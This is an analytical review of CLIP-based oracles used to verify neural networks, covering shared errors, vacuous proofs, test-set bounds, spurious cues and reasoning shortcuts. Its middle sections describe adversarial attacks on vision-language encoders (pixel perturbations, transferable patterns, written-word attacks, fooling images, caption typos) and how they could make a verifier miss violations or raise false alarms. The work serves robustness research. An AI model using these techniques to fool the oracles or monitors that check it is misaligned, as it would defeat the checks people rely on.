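CLIP and ResNet18 are a better test of the advice because they differ in training data and architecture. CLIP is a transformer trained on captioned pictures, while ResNet18 is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels. Hu and colleagues ran both on RIVAL10's 5,000 test photographs, and ResNet18 misclassified 163. CLIP misclassified about 1.2% of all the photographs, so if its errors were independent of ResNet18's, it should have misclassified about two of those 163. It misclassified 18, or 11%, nine times its usual rate. The overlap was proportionally larger for trucks, where CLIP also misclassified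 6 of the 28 photographs that ResNet18 got wrong.

If CLIP served as the oracle for the ten properties of the form "if the picture shows class c, the network outputs c", it would expose 145 of the 163 failures, so different training data and a different architecture help a lot. CLIP also misclassifies the other 18 pictures, so the property about the true class would not apply to them. Some of these might still violate the property for the class CLIP chose, if the network under test chose a different one. The two networks most likely share these failures because some photographs are hard for any network, for instance when the object is small or the label is debatable. Their training data may also be more similar than they seem, since ImageNet's photographs came from the web as well.

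The scalable version of Con_spec gives up much of this independence for speed. Its mapped oracle computes concept scores from the tested network's own embeddings, using the affine map into CLIP's space. Two pictures with the same embedding get the same label from the network and the same concept scores from the mapped oracle, so a property stated this way cannot distinguish them, even if one shows a truck and the other a dog.

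The photograph of a plane shows the effect: ResNet18 and the mapped oracle both label it "ship". Mangal and colleagues also print a photograph of a ship that both label "frog", although CLIP recognises the ship when it uses its own encoder.

Of the 145 ResNet18 failures that CLIP itself gets right, the mapped oracle gets 61 wrong. Using ResNet18's own encoder in place of CLIP's therefore raises the share of failures that the oracle misjudges from 11% to at least 37%.

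Hu and colleagues got better evidence about the cause by deliberately damaging ResNet18. When they randomised the weights of two units in each convolutional layer of the encoder, the network made 4,676 errors on pictures that CLIP classified correctly, and the mapped oracle was also wrong in 4,271 of those cases (91%). When they damaged only the head, which the mapped oracle does not use, the oracle was wrong in just 101 of 4,672 such cases (about 2%). The oracle therefore shares most of the errors caused by faults in the encoder, which it has in common with the network, but very few of those caused by faults in the head.

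An attack on the network had a similar effect to damage to the encoder. Small changes to the pixels, each at most 8/255 of the full range, reduced ResNet18's accuracy to zero. Hu and colleagues traced 93% of the errors to the encoder, meaning the mapped oracle was wrong too, although the attack targeted only ResNet18. When the attack made ResNet18 classify pictures of other classes as "truck", those pictures satisfied most of the comparisons expected of trucks.

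Mangal and colleagues could answer that their property concerns what the network represents, since they expect it to be "more aware" of wheels than of ears when it outputs "truck". On this reading, the oracle made no error on the photograph of the plane, because the network did represent the plane as a ship. The reply is fair, but it means that a proof shows only that the head's label fits the encoder's representation, and leaves open whether the representation fits the photograph. Hu and colleagues use the mapped oracle in this narrower sense, treating its disagreement with CLIP as a sign of a fault in the encoder.

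### Vacuous satisfaction

If the oracle misses every sign, G is empty and G ⊆ B holds for any network. This is vacuous satisfaction, where "if A then B" holds only because the oracle never judges A true.

The problem comes from model checking, a technique for testing whether every possible behaviour of a system satisfies a formula. *LASA* (2025), on verifying computer chips, gives the usual example: a system that must follow every request with a grant satisfies this requirement vacuously if it never sends a request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition to work by Beatty and Bryant in 1994, under the name "antecedent failure". Later researchers extended the definition to any part of a formula, so that a system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula holds and some part of it has no effect on the result. If a part occurs only once, it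 can be tested by replacing it with "true" and then with "false". The part has no effect if the formula's truth is the same both times.

In the stop-sign property, the part to replace is "f(x) = decelerate". Replacing it with "true" makes the property always hold. If it is replaced with "false", the property holds only if g never outputs "yes" for a picture in the region. A verifier can check the "false" version without f, so the check should usually be easier than the original proof.

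Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) argued that such a check should accompany every run of a model checker, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that it has become standard in commercial tools. For example, the tool in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) checks after each proof whether the system can ever meet the condition, and reports vacuous results separately. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, Kupferman and Vardi also generate an "interesting witness", a behaviour that satisfies the requirement and contains a request. For a learned oracle, the witness would be a picture that g accepts and on which f brakes. A person could then check whether the picture shows a stop sign.

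The proofs of P1 on traffic signs probably needed this check. In the published version of their paper, Xie and colleagues add to their remark about low resolution that they believe P1 was "vacuously true" because g "did not detect the correct class". They do not report testing this, but it is a simpler explanation for the 50 proofs than pairs of networks agreeing even on noise. Training could easily have produced a g that never outputs "yes", because g had to pick out a single class. If the dataset's 43 classes were equally common, an oracle that always output "no" would be right about nearly 98% of the pictures.

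The properties in the P1 queries on the handwritten digits were not vacuous, because each counterexample is an input for which g output "yes". The traffic-sign proofs are the only proofs in the experiment, and nobody has shown that any of them constrains the network under test. Another 50 queries, on oracles with 15 hidden units each, would have been enough to check whether the traffic-sign properties were vacuous.

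The wording of a property can also make it vacuous. Suppose a picture "has" a concept only if that concept outscores every other concept on a list. If the list includes both wheels and a metallic surface, no picture can have both, so every classifier satisfies the rule about metallic surfaces, wheels and ears.

*VerusEval* points out that a proof is just as empty when its conclusion is always true. If wheels outscored ears for every vector in a region, any head would satisfy the truck property there. Hu and colleagues found that correctly classified trucks usually satisfy tail > beak, though trucks have neither, so some comparisons may well be true for reasons unrelated to the picture.

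Passing a vacuity check is still a weak result, because the oracle only has to accept one picture, even if that picture is noise. An oracle that recognised only one stop sign in 1,000 would pass. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) deals with a similar problem in agents trained by reward to satisfy a logical formula, and measures vacuity on their successful runs. The comparable figure for an oracle is the share of real stop signs for which it outputs "yes". Measuring this requires labelled pictures.

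### What a test set can establish about the oracle

Suppose developers test g on n pictures of stop signs and it recognises all of them. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Testing 3,000 signs without a miss therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a miss rate above roughly 0.1%. This bound holds only if all 3,000 pictures show stop signs. If only a tenth of them did, as in the invented set above, the test would include about 300 signs and the bound would rise to about 1%.

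This bound on the oracle's miss rate also applies to the car, because a verified network ignores only signs that g missed. With 95% confidence, the car ignores at most about one sign in 1,000 among pictures like those in the test. This is true however much f's errors overlap with g's, provided the developers finished g before testing it.

They could reach the same bound without a proof by running f on the 3,000 pictures and finding that it brakes every time. The advantage of the oracle is that one test of g covers every network that later satisfies the oracle property, including networks nobody has trained yet.

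Neither route establishes the intended property, which covers every picture in the region. A miss rate of 0.1% allows many missed signs over a car's lifetime. Even a rate of zero would describe only pictures from the same source as the test, so a test on clear daytime photographs gives no bound on the miss rate in fog or for signs covered in stickers. The region is usually far larger than any such source. There are 256²⁵⁶ possible 16×16 pictures with 256 shades of grey per pixel, a number with 617 digits.

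Mangal and colleagues say that limiting the region to pictures like those in the test is an unsolved problem, because nobody knows how to describe such pictures mathematically without leaving some out or including others that don't belong.

Xie and colleagues use formal verification because of the limits of testing, but they can check their oracle only by testing it. A picture altered to fool g may be so unlikely to arise by chance that no random test set would contain one.

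## Images that fool CLIP and similar encoders

For CLIP, pictures that a random test set would never contain are easy to make on purpose. Researchers have found four ways to upset its matching of pictures and captions, which differ in what they change:

| What changes | What CLIP then reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many pixels, each by a tiny amount | A wrong caption, often one the attacker chose | A picture of an aeroplane matches "frog" |
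| A written word in the scene | The word instead of the object | A clock beside a note reading "taxi" matches "taxi" |
| The whole picture | A strong match for many captions at once | One unrecognisable picture outscores ten paintings on their own titles |
| The caption | Different scores for the same picture | A misspelt query retrieves unrelated photographs |

Researchers ran these attacks on CLIP and similar encoders used as classifiers, search tools or parts of larger models, but never on an oracle inside a proof. The attacks' effect on a property is therefore inferred from how an oracle uses the encoder's scores.

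### Small changes to the pixels

Let φ(x) be the embedding of a picture x, and let t₁, …, t_K be the embeddings of K captions, of which caption y is correct. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, define an attack as a picture z that meets two conditions:

- cos(φ(z), t_k) is largest for some caption k other than y;
- no pixel value of z differs from the corresponding value of x by more than ε.

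If CLIP classifies x correctly, such a z is a counterexample to CLIP's local robustness around x. Attackers who have CLIP's weights can search for one by computing whether making each pixel brighter or darker would favour the wrong caption, shifting each pixel slightly that way, and repeating.

Images that fool CLIP are easy to make. In January 2021, about a week after OpenAI presented CLIP, Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* tested the model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. CLIP classified 87% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Altering a picture in fewer than 100 steps was typically enough to make CLIP give a wrong class of Fort's choice a probability above 90%.

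Fort then changed the captions after the attack. An aeroplane image altered to match "frog" also matched "toad", and one altered to match "deer" also matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". Such long descriptions worked much less reliably than synonyms, and Fort gives examples instead of success rates. Still, the result suggests that rewording a concept, or averaging several wordings as Mangal and colleagues do, would offer little protection.

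Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CLIP on 14 datasets with ε = 2/255, a change they describe as completely imperceptible. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% on 13 of them and to 0.1% on the other. Larger encoders do no better. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues tested three standard encoders of increasing size, which classified between 76% and 78% of ImageNet correctly. All three scored 0.0% under attack at the same ε. Encoders trained on attacked pictures kept part of their accuracy. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) still assumes that CLIP is sensitive to invisible changes, and uses that sensitivity to detect attacks.

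An accuracy of 0.0% means that the neighbourhood of practically every test photograph contains a picture that CLIP gets wrong. Suppose a verifier uses CLIP as its oracle and takes such a neighbourhood around a photograph of a stop sign as the input region. CLIP labels some picture in that region "empty road", and a car that accelerates when shown that picture commits a hidden violation.

CLIP probably also detects signs in some images that differ only slightly from a photo of an empty road, since Fort could choose which wrong class CLIP assigned to an image. A perfect driving network would then fail verification because it wouldn't brake for signs that aren't there.

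One might expect these errors to be isolated points that a little random noise would correct. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, tested this by adding random noise n to a picture and measuring how far its embedding moved:

τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖.

Noise of up to 4/255 moved the embeddings of attacked pictures less than those of clean pictures, and only stronger noise moved them substantially. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability", and it contradicts an earlier finding for other classifiers. If a developer checked CLIP's output by running it again on slightly noisy copies of an attacked picture, CLIP would tend to repeat the mistake.

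Con_spec's input regions are boxes of embeddings, with no limit on how the pixels may change. A proof over a box covers every image whose embedding falls inside it, including attacked images, so no pixel attack can produce a counterexample there. But an attack can move a photograph of a dog into the box for trucks. The network then outputs "truck", the concept scores computed from the same embedding are higher for wheels than for ears, and the property holds for the dog. The attack by Hu and colleagues on ResNet18 had a similar effect, though they did not check whether the altered pictures fell inside a verified box. An attack could also move a photograph of a truck out of the box, where the proof no longer applies.

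### One pattern that misleads many encoders

These attacks use the weights of the encoder they target. Keeping the oracle secret or checking its results against a second encoder gives only limited protection, because some attacks also fool encoders that the attacker has never used.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a single pattern δ that they could add to any picture. With no entry of δ larger than 12/255, they minimised the average of

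cos(φᵢ(x + δ), φᵢ(x))

over many pictures x and many encoders φᵢ. This moves each altered picture's embedding away from the original one. Captions play no part in the calculation, so the attacker doesn't need to know which concepts an oracle will look for. The largest run drew on a pool of 64 public encoders. At each step it used 16 of them, favouring those that the pattern had so far fooled least.

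Huang and colleagues then tried the pattern on nine encoders outside the pool. These included five of OpenAI's CLIP models and newer relatives such as SigLIP and MetaCLIP. They report the share of normal accuracy that the encoders lost, which is not the same as accuracy under attack:

| Pictures | Share of normal accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6% |
| Models of car | 64.6% |
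| ImageNet | 63.4% |
| Average over eight datasets | 75.6% |

At this rate, an encoder that normally recognised half of the traffic signs would recognise about 5% of them. The signs come from the same German collection that Xie and colleagues used for their specification networks. The nine other encoders lost 48% of their accuracy on average when the pattern was made with only one encoder, and 69% when it was made with a pool of 16.

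The changes are six times as large as those that reduced CLIP to 0.0%, so these pictures would fall outside a neighbourhood of 2/255. Many of the patterns look to a person like buildings mixed with meaningless lettering, but the encoders match them with quite different things, such as cheese.

Agreement between two CLIP-like oracles about a picture is therefore weaker evidence than their separate training suggests. The published averages don't show how often the nine encoders chose the same wrong caption. Where they chose different ones, comparing their answers would still expose the attack. But Huang and colleagues also made patterns that push pictures towards a chosen caption, and wherever such a pattern transfers, the encoders would agree on the wrong answer.

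Adversarial images transfer even more easily between models that share an encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, two models that describe images, have different language models but both use OpenAI's CLIP to process the image. When Schlarmann and colleagues altered photographs to mislead OpenFlamingo and gave them to LLaVA, LLaVA's caption quality score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. A CLIP oracle would therefore be a poor check on a driving network built on CLIP's encoder. One altered image could make the oracle miss the stop sign and the car fail to brake, so the verifier would find no violation.

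### Words written in the scene

CLIP can also read text in images, and it often gives a written word more weight than the object beside it. *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes this to training on captions. Captions for pictures of book covers and shop signs presumably often repeat the words in the picture, so reading helps CLIP match images to captions.

CLIP has internal units that respond to a concept in any form, including written text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines these units, and OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* summarises the findings. One unit responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and placing dollar signs over a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, describes how certain components in the later layers of the image encoder copy information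 from the parts of the picture that contain text into the vector CLIP uses to compute the final similarity. The weakness appears in both small and large models. *QuISE* (2026) also traces it to the image encoder, where written and visual concepts are entangled. A high concept score for "taxi" can therefore come from either a taxi or the written word in the image.

The early experiments needed only pen and paper, or an image editor. Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, found that CLIP classified an apple with the word "bee" over it as a bee, in one case with more than 98% confidence. The word "beetle", which was not among the possible answers, also produced "bee". Adding the word "bike" in small letters to a picture of an old car lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, but larger words did change it. CLIP also classified a stop sign as a stop watch, perhaps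 because of the word painted on the sign.

In *Pixels still beat text* (March 2021), Fort pasted a handwritten label naming the correct class onto each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, which raised CLIP's accuracy from 87% to 100%. Small pixel changes could still make CLIP assign a labelled picture to any other class, and the label made this no harder. The word on a stop sign may make the sign easier for CLIP to recognise, but this evidence suggests it would not stop a pixel attack.

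The largest test with real handwriting is by Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*. They photographed 1,162 scenes, each with an object and an unrelated word on a sticky note, and made a second version of every picture with the word covered up. The models had to choose between two answers, the object and the written word. Accuracy across 99 CLIP-like encoders fell by 26 percentage points on average, and a larger note did more damage. The models differed widely:

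| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336 pixels) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's CLIP chose the object in 33.9% of the pictures and the word in the rest, whereas guessing between the two options would be right half the time. Both LLaVA models use this encoder, which suggests that a larger language model can partly compensate for its weakness. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may well do better.

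The weakness can also pass from one encoder to another through the training data. Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders with the same architecture and training method but different data. With the words visible, an encoder trained on an unfiltered collection kept 89% accuracy, while one trained on pictures that OpenAI's CLIP had selected from that collection had 71%. An oracle trained on data selected by CLIP may therefore have the same weakness, even if none of its weights came from CLIP.

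In this test, the written word was always one of the two answers. An oracle that compares "stop sign" only with "speed limit sign" and "empty road" might be unaffected by a note reading "taxi". It would be more vulnerable to words close to its own captions, and the test's vocabulary includes "pedestrian" and "no left turn". A note reading "speed limit" on a stop sign could make the oracle miss the sign, hiding a violation, while a poster reading "stop sign" could cause a false alarm. In Con_spec's truck property, the word "wheels" beside a dog that the network misclassifies as a truck could raise the wheels score above the ears score, hiding the violation.

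A sticky note changes some pixels by far more than 2/255, so a small neighbourhood around a clean photograph contains no picture with a note added. If the region instead lets the pixels inside a box take any value, it contains every word that fits in the box, in any handwriting. The autoencoder that Xie and colleagues use to exclude unnatural inputs would probably not help, because a photograph of a sign with a note on it is an ordinary one.

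### Fooling images and the modality gap

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single picture that CLIP would match with many captions at once. Such a picture is a fooling image, one that scores as a strong match for concepts people do not see in it. They chose the picture x to maximise its lowest score:

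maximise over x the value of min_k cos(φ(x), t_k).

When the minimum score is raised, each step improves the picture's fit to the caption that currently fits worst. Raising the average could produce a picture that fits a few captions very well and the others badly.

The first experiments used the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, and made fooling images in three ways. One method started from random pixels and followed CLIP's gradients. Another altered an existing picture by at most 15/255 per pixel. The third, which did not need CLIP's weights, generated pictures, scored them with CLIP and kept searching near the best ones. It took more than half a million pictures.

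| Picture | Scores on the ten titles |
|---|---|
| Each real painting, on its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Fooling image from random pixels | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Fooling image from an existing picture | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Fooling image found without the weights | 0.32 to 0.38 |

By CLIP's scores, the picture made from random pixels therefore fits "Mona Lisa" much better than the *Mona Lisa* does, and the same is true of the nine other titles. Freiberger and colleagues also fooled two newer models, SigLIP and BLIP. A version of CLIP with a different type of image encoder was somewhat less vulnerable.

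The real paintings' low scores are normal for CLIP. Even a picture and a fitting caption usually reach only about 0.3. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explained in *Mind the Gap* that this happens because image and text embeddings lie in separate parts of the shared space, a separation they named the modality gap.

A small example shows how the gap allows a fooling image. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, the third is 0 for every natural picture, and two captions have the embeddings (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The best natural match is (1, 0, 0) for the first caption and (0, 1, 0) for the second, each with a cosine of 0.6. The vector (0, 0, 1) scores 0.8 on both captions. No natural picture has that embedding, but an attacker who can set every pixel freely may be able to make an image that does.

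For this to work, the captions must have a direction in common, and the published scores imply that they do. If a unit-length embedding has a cosine of at least 0.54 with each of ten unit-length caption vectors, the average of those ten vectors must be at least 0.54 long. Ten perpendicular vectors would have an average only 1/√10, or about 0.32, long. The titles of ten very different paintings must therefore have an average cosine with one another of at least 0.21 in CLIP's space.

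This may also be why the effect spreads to captions that nobody targeted. Freiberger and colleagues made a fooling image for 25 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It scored higher than 99.9% of the real pictures of those classes on their own labels, and higher than 87% of the real pictures, on average, in the 975 other classes. In another test they targeted half of the words for kinds of dog, and the image scored only slightly lower on most of the remaining words. So adding a new caption to an oracle's list would not reliably exclude an old fooling image.

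To test whether the gap was responsible, they moved the image and text embeddings towards each other, each by a quarter of the distance between their averages. The fooling image for 25 classes then beat only 3.2% of the real pictures. But a new fooling image made against the shifted embeddings beat 63%. The gap seems to explain part of the weakness, but much of it remains unexplained.

Researchers also disagree about why the gap exists. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the two encoders' random starting weights, which place their outputs in separate narrow cones, and to training that preserves the distance. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that removes such causes but still produces a gap, and concludes that contrastive training itself creates one. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, such as too little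 training or captions that contain less information than the pictures, and notes that narrowing the gap after training can harm performance. According to *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026), the gap's effect depends on how a system turns embeddings into an answer.

The rover monitor described by Mavridou and colleagues counts a statement as true if its CLIP score exceeds 0.4. If the monitor's scores were on the same scale as those for the paintings, every real painting would fail the test for its own title, and the best fooling image would pass for all ten. The monitor could then record that the rover was on the path and had reached the cone at the same time. If an oracle instead picks the best caption from a list, the fooling image raises all the scores together, so differences as small as that between 0.54 and 0.55 decide the verdict, and a comparison such as wheels > ears could go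 either way for reasons unrelated to either feature.

A property that covers every possible combination of pixel values includes fooling images in its input region. If the oracle detects a stop sign in one of these images and the car drives on, the verifier can report a false alarm. Small neighbourhoods probably contain no images that match many captions at once, since Freiberger and colleagues got poor results when they limited the change to 10/255 or less. An autoencoder might also exclude images that look like noise.

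Boxes of embeddings are harder to judge. The fooling image made from an existing picture still resembles that picture, yet the cosine between their embeddings is only 0.29. An image can evidently have an embedding far from those of natural pictures that look like it. This weakens one defence of Con_spec, that counterexamples in the empty parts of a box don't matter because no picture would produce them. An unnatural picture might produce them, though nobody seems to have checked whether a fooling image falls inside one of the boxes.

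### Small changes to the caption

CLIP's text encoder, which processes captions, is fragile too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used CLIP to search a collection of photographs with 1,000 written queries. They changed one or two characters in each query, without creating a new English word, to move its embedding towards that of an unrelated sentence. With OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the right photograph came first for 49% of the original queries, 37% after one change and 31% after two. For the largest encoder they tested this way, the figures were 61%, 48% and 38%.

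They also used the text encoder alone to sort news texts by topic. Changing one character in each text, this time without the rule about new words, reduced the accuracy of ViT-L/14 from 74% to 45%, and four changes reduced it to close to zero.

These are the most harmful changes a search could find, and an accidental typo would usually do less harm. The people who write a property also have no reason to attack their own captions. But the results show how much a concept score can depend on spelling details that a reader would overlook.

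In the earlier example of Con_spec's comparison, a picture with the embedding (3, 4) violated the truck property because its cosine was 0.6 with "wheels" and 0.8 with "ears". Suppose a misspelling moved "ears" from (0, 1) to (−0.6, 0.8). Its cosine with the picture would be (−1.8 + 3.2)/5 = 0.28, so "wheels" would score higher and the violation would disappear, even though neither the picture nor the network under test had changed. A different error could create a false alarm instead.

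The property ranges over pictures or their embeddings and treats each caption's embedding as a constant, so no input region contains these caption variations. "A stop sign" and "a red stop sign by the road" therefore define different oracle properties, and a proof of one doesn't establish the other. Averaging several wordings should make the result depend less on any one of them. Repeating the proof with other wordings would take little computation for Con_spec's linear problems. Developers can also read the captions, so a spelling mistake is much easier to find than an error in the image encoder.

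## Spurious cues that stand in for the intended concept

An oracle that relies on a spurious cue can misjudge an ordinary, unaltered photograph. For example, an oracle that responds to crossroads instead of stop signs can miss a stop sign in a car park. The cue is plainly visible, unlike the small pixel changes in an adversarial example. Testing can still miss the problem. If all 3,000 signs in a test set were photographed at crossroads, this oracle would recognise every one. The resulting upper bound of about 0.1% on its miss rate would be correct for signs at crossroads but would not apply to signs in car parks.

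### Backgrounds

CLIP learned from photographs that usually show animals in typical settings, such as polar bears on snow and vultures in the sky. To measure how much it relies on these settings, Wang, Lin and colleagues built a test set called CounterAnimal, described in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). It contains 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from a wildlife site. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and kept two backgrounds for each animal, those on which a particular CLIP model did best and worst. The model had to choose among the 1,000 class names of ImageNet.

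| Animal | Easier background | Accuracy | Harder background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

If this model were the oracle for a property that begins "if the picture shows a vulture", it would miss 12% of the vultures in the sky and 58% of those in trees, and each miss could hide a violation of the property.

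The CLIP model used to select the backgrounds was bound to lose accuracy, and it lost 30 percentage points overall. The 20 other CLIP models in the study are better evidence, and they lost between 9 and 24 points. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data lost less, but adding more training data did not reliably help. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels lost 8 to 20 points. Among ViT-B/16 models, the ImageNet network lost 10 points and the CLIP models lost 14 to 21. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are less affected by these cues, though the comparison favours those networks because the backgrounds were selected using a CLIP model.

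Photographs with different backgrounds also differ in other ways. A flamingo against the sky is probably flying, while one in water is standing. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) therefore looked for the part of the picture behind each of CLIP's mistakes by hiding one group of image patches at a time and recording how far the concept score fell. Background accounted for only 6.2% of the errors on CounterAnimal's easier photographs and 7.3% on the harder ones. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise argues that backgrounds alone cannot explain the gaps in CounterAnimal.

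This method finds the evidence for the wrong label, but not why the right label scored lower. Suppose an image of a polar bear on snow scores 0.30 for "polar bear", with 0.04 of that due to the snow, and 0.27 for "brown bear", due to the animal's shape. On grass, the "polar bear" score falls to 0.26, so the model picks "brown bear". Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a confusion between similar animals, although the label changed because the snow was missing.

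Tests that keep the animal and replace the background avoid much of this difficulty. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that when cut-out birds were placed on new backgrounds, OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88% of waterbirds on water but 70% on land. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of scene each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 points on average, with almost no drop for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the edited images may explain part of the drop.

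Making the objects smaller reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's four models from 48–58% to 22–32%, and roughly doubled the share of errors due to background, from about 15% to about 33%. A driving oracle would have the same problem, since a stop sign occupies few pixels at the distance where a car should start to brake.

To study why CLIP learns backgrounds, Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified version with linear encoders, in which each picture has one number for the object and one for the background. They assumed that the background matches the class in nearly all training pairs and that its signal is strong and less noisy than the object's. They proved that the trained model then misclassifies at least about half of the pictures in which the background doesn't match the object, which is no better than chance when there are two classes. The theorem covers only this extreme case, but an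 experiment with real encoders gave a consistent result. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each of nine classes usually came with its own background colour. CLIP's training method protected against the colour cue no better than ordinary training on labels, even when the captions named the colour.

A background can also lead a model to detect an object that isn't there. Agarwal and colleagues show a photograph that CLIP labels "croquet ball" because of the grass. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same fault in larger models that answer questions about pictures. A stop-sign oracle with this fault would report a sign at a crossroads that has none.

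Xie and colleagues advise training the oracle and the network under test on different data, but this probably protects less against spurious cues than against random errors. Stop signs usually stand at crossroads, whoever takes the photographs, so two separately collected datasets can contain the same cue. All the CLIP models and ImageNet networks in CounterAnimal did worse on the harder backgrounds, despite their different training sets. These averages don't show how often two networks fail on the same photograph. But if the car and the oracle both rely on crossroads to recognise stop signs, the car can ignore the sign at the car park and still satisfy the oracle property.

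### Negation, position, number and similar words

Properties often do more than name an object. They may require that the object is absent, that it is in a certain place, or that there are two of it. CLIP's training does little to teach these distinctions, because the model only has to match each picture with its own caption among the others in the batch. The background tests don't measure this weakness, so the first three cases below are inferred from the training method and have no error rates.

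People who write captions rarely list what is missing from a picture, so CLIP has seen few examples of what "a photo with no ears" means, and the word "ears" may pull the caption's vector towards pictures of animals. A property such as "if the network outputs 'truck', then 'no ears' scores higher than 'ears'" would then compare two similar vectors, and the result might have little to do with whether the picture shows ears.

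Mangal and colleagues avoid this by putting the "not" outside the caption. In Con_spec, "not has ears" means only that some other concept on the user's list scores at least as high as "ears". A picture of a dog sitting in a truck might score 0.27 for wheels and 0.24 for ears. If wheels are on the list, the formula "not has ears" is true even though the ears are visible. The rule that metallic pictures with wheels and no ears must get the label "truck" or "car" could then apply to this picture, in which case a network that answers "dog" would cause a false alarm. Mangal and colleagues also suggest moving logical words into the captions in future, as in "wheels and metallic", which would make the formulas simpler but depend more on how well CLIP handles such words.

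Relative position raises a similar problem. A property might require braking for "a pedestrian in front of a car". The caption "a car in front of a pedestrian" contains the same words, but the two captions will rarely appear in the same training batch, so ignoring word order adds almost nothing to an encoder's training loss. An oracle built on such an encoder might confuse a person in the car's path with a person standing behind a parked car.

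A property about number could require the car to wait while "two pedestrians" are crossing. If the oracle matches a picture of two people crossing with "one pedestrian", the property doesn't require the car to wait for the second person.

The evidence is more direct for words that are easy to confuse. *From What to How* (2025) describes over 220 cases in which CLIP scored the wrong pictures highly, some involving ambiguous words such as "crane" or compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat". CLIP resisted spurious cues better than linear classifiers did but handled ambiguous words much worse. A property for a building site that mentions "a crane overhead" could therefore apply to a bird. Fuller captions helped with some kinds of failure more than others.

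CLIP may not precisely distinguish similar terms with small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon" (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026, *Attack logics, not outputs*). Suppose a property requires the label "stop sign" for anything red and octagonal. If the oracle reports a stop sign as circular, the property no longer applies, and a wrong label goes undetected. If it reports a round, red no-entry sign as octagonal, the correct label is flagged as a violation.

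### Reasoning shortcuts

An oracle can have every concept wrong and still give the right result for a whole rule. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies this in neuro-symbolic systems, where a network extracts concepts from a picture and logical rules turn them into an answer. The training data usually contain the correct answers but not the concepts. A reasoning shortcut is a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the real concepts.

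Their example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network has the two concepts the wrong way round, and somebody later reuses it in an ambulance that may ignore red lights but must stop for pedestrians:

| Scene | Concepts reported | Car must stop? | Ambulance must stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, green light | Red light | Yes, correct | No, wrong |
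| Empty road, red light | Pedestrian | Yes, correct | Yes, wrong |
| Pedestrian and red light | Both | Yes, correct | Yes, correct |
| Neither | Neither | No, correct | No, correct |

For the car, the oracle property matches the intended property in every scene, so a proof with this oracle is as good as a proof with a perfect one. The ambulance, however, could be proven to satisfy the oracle property and still drive at a pedestrian when the light is green.

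Marconato and colleagues give a formula for the number of shortcuts. Let g now stand for the real concepts in a scene, α(g) for the concepts that the network reports, and β for the rule that turns concepts into an answer. The formula counts the functions α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

In the car example, a pedestrian and a red light can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. When neither is present, the network must report neither, since any other report would make the car stop. For each of the other three combinations, it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, and the car will still stop. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 functions from real to reported concepts give the right answer. One of them reports the concepts correctly and the other 26 are shortcuts, even though the data contain every combination.

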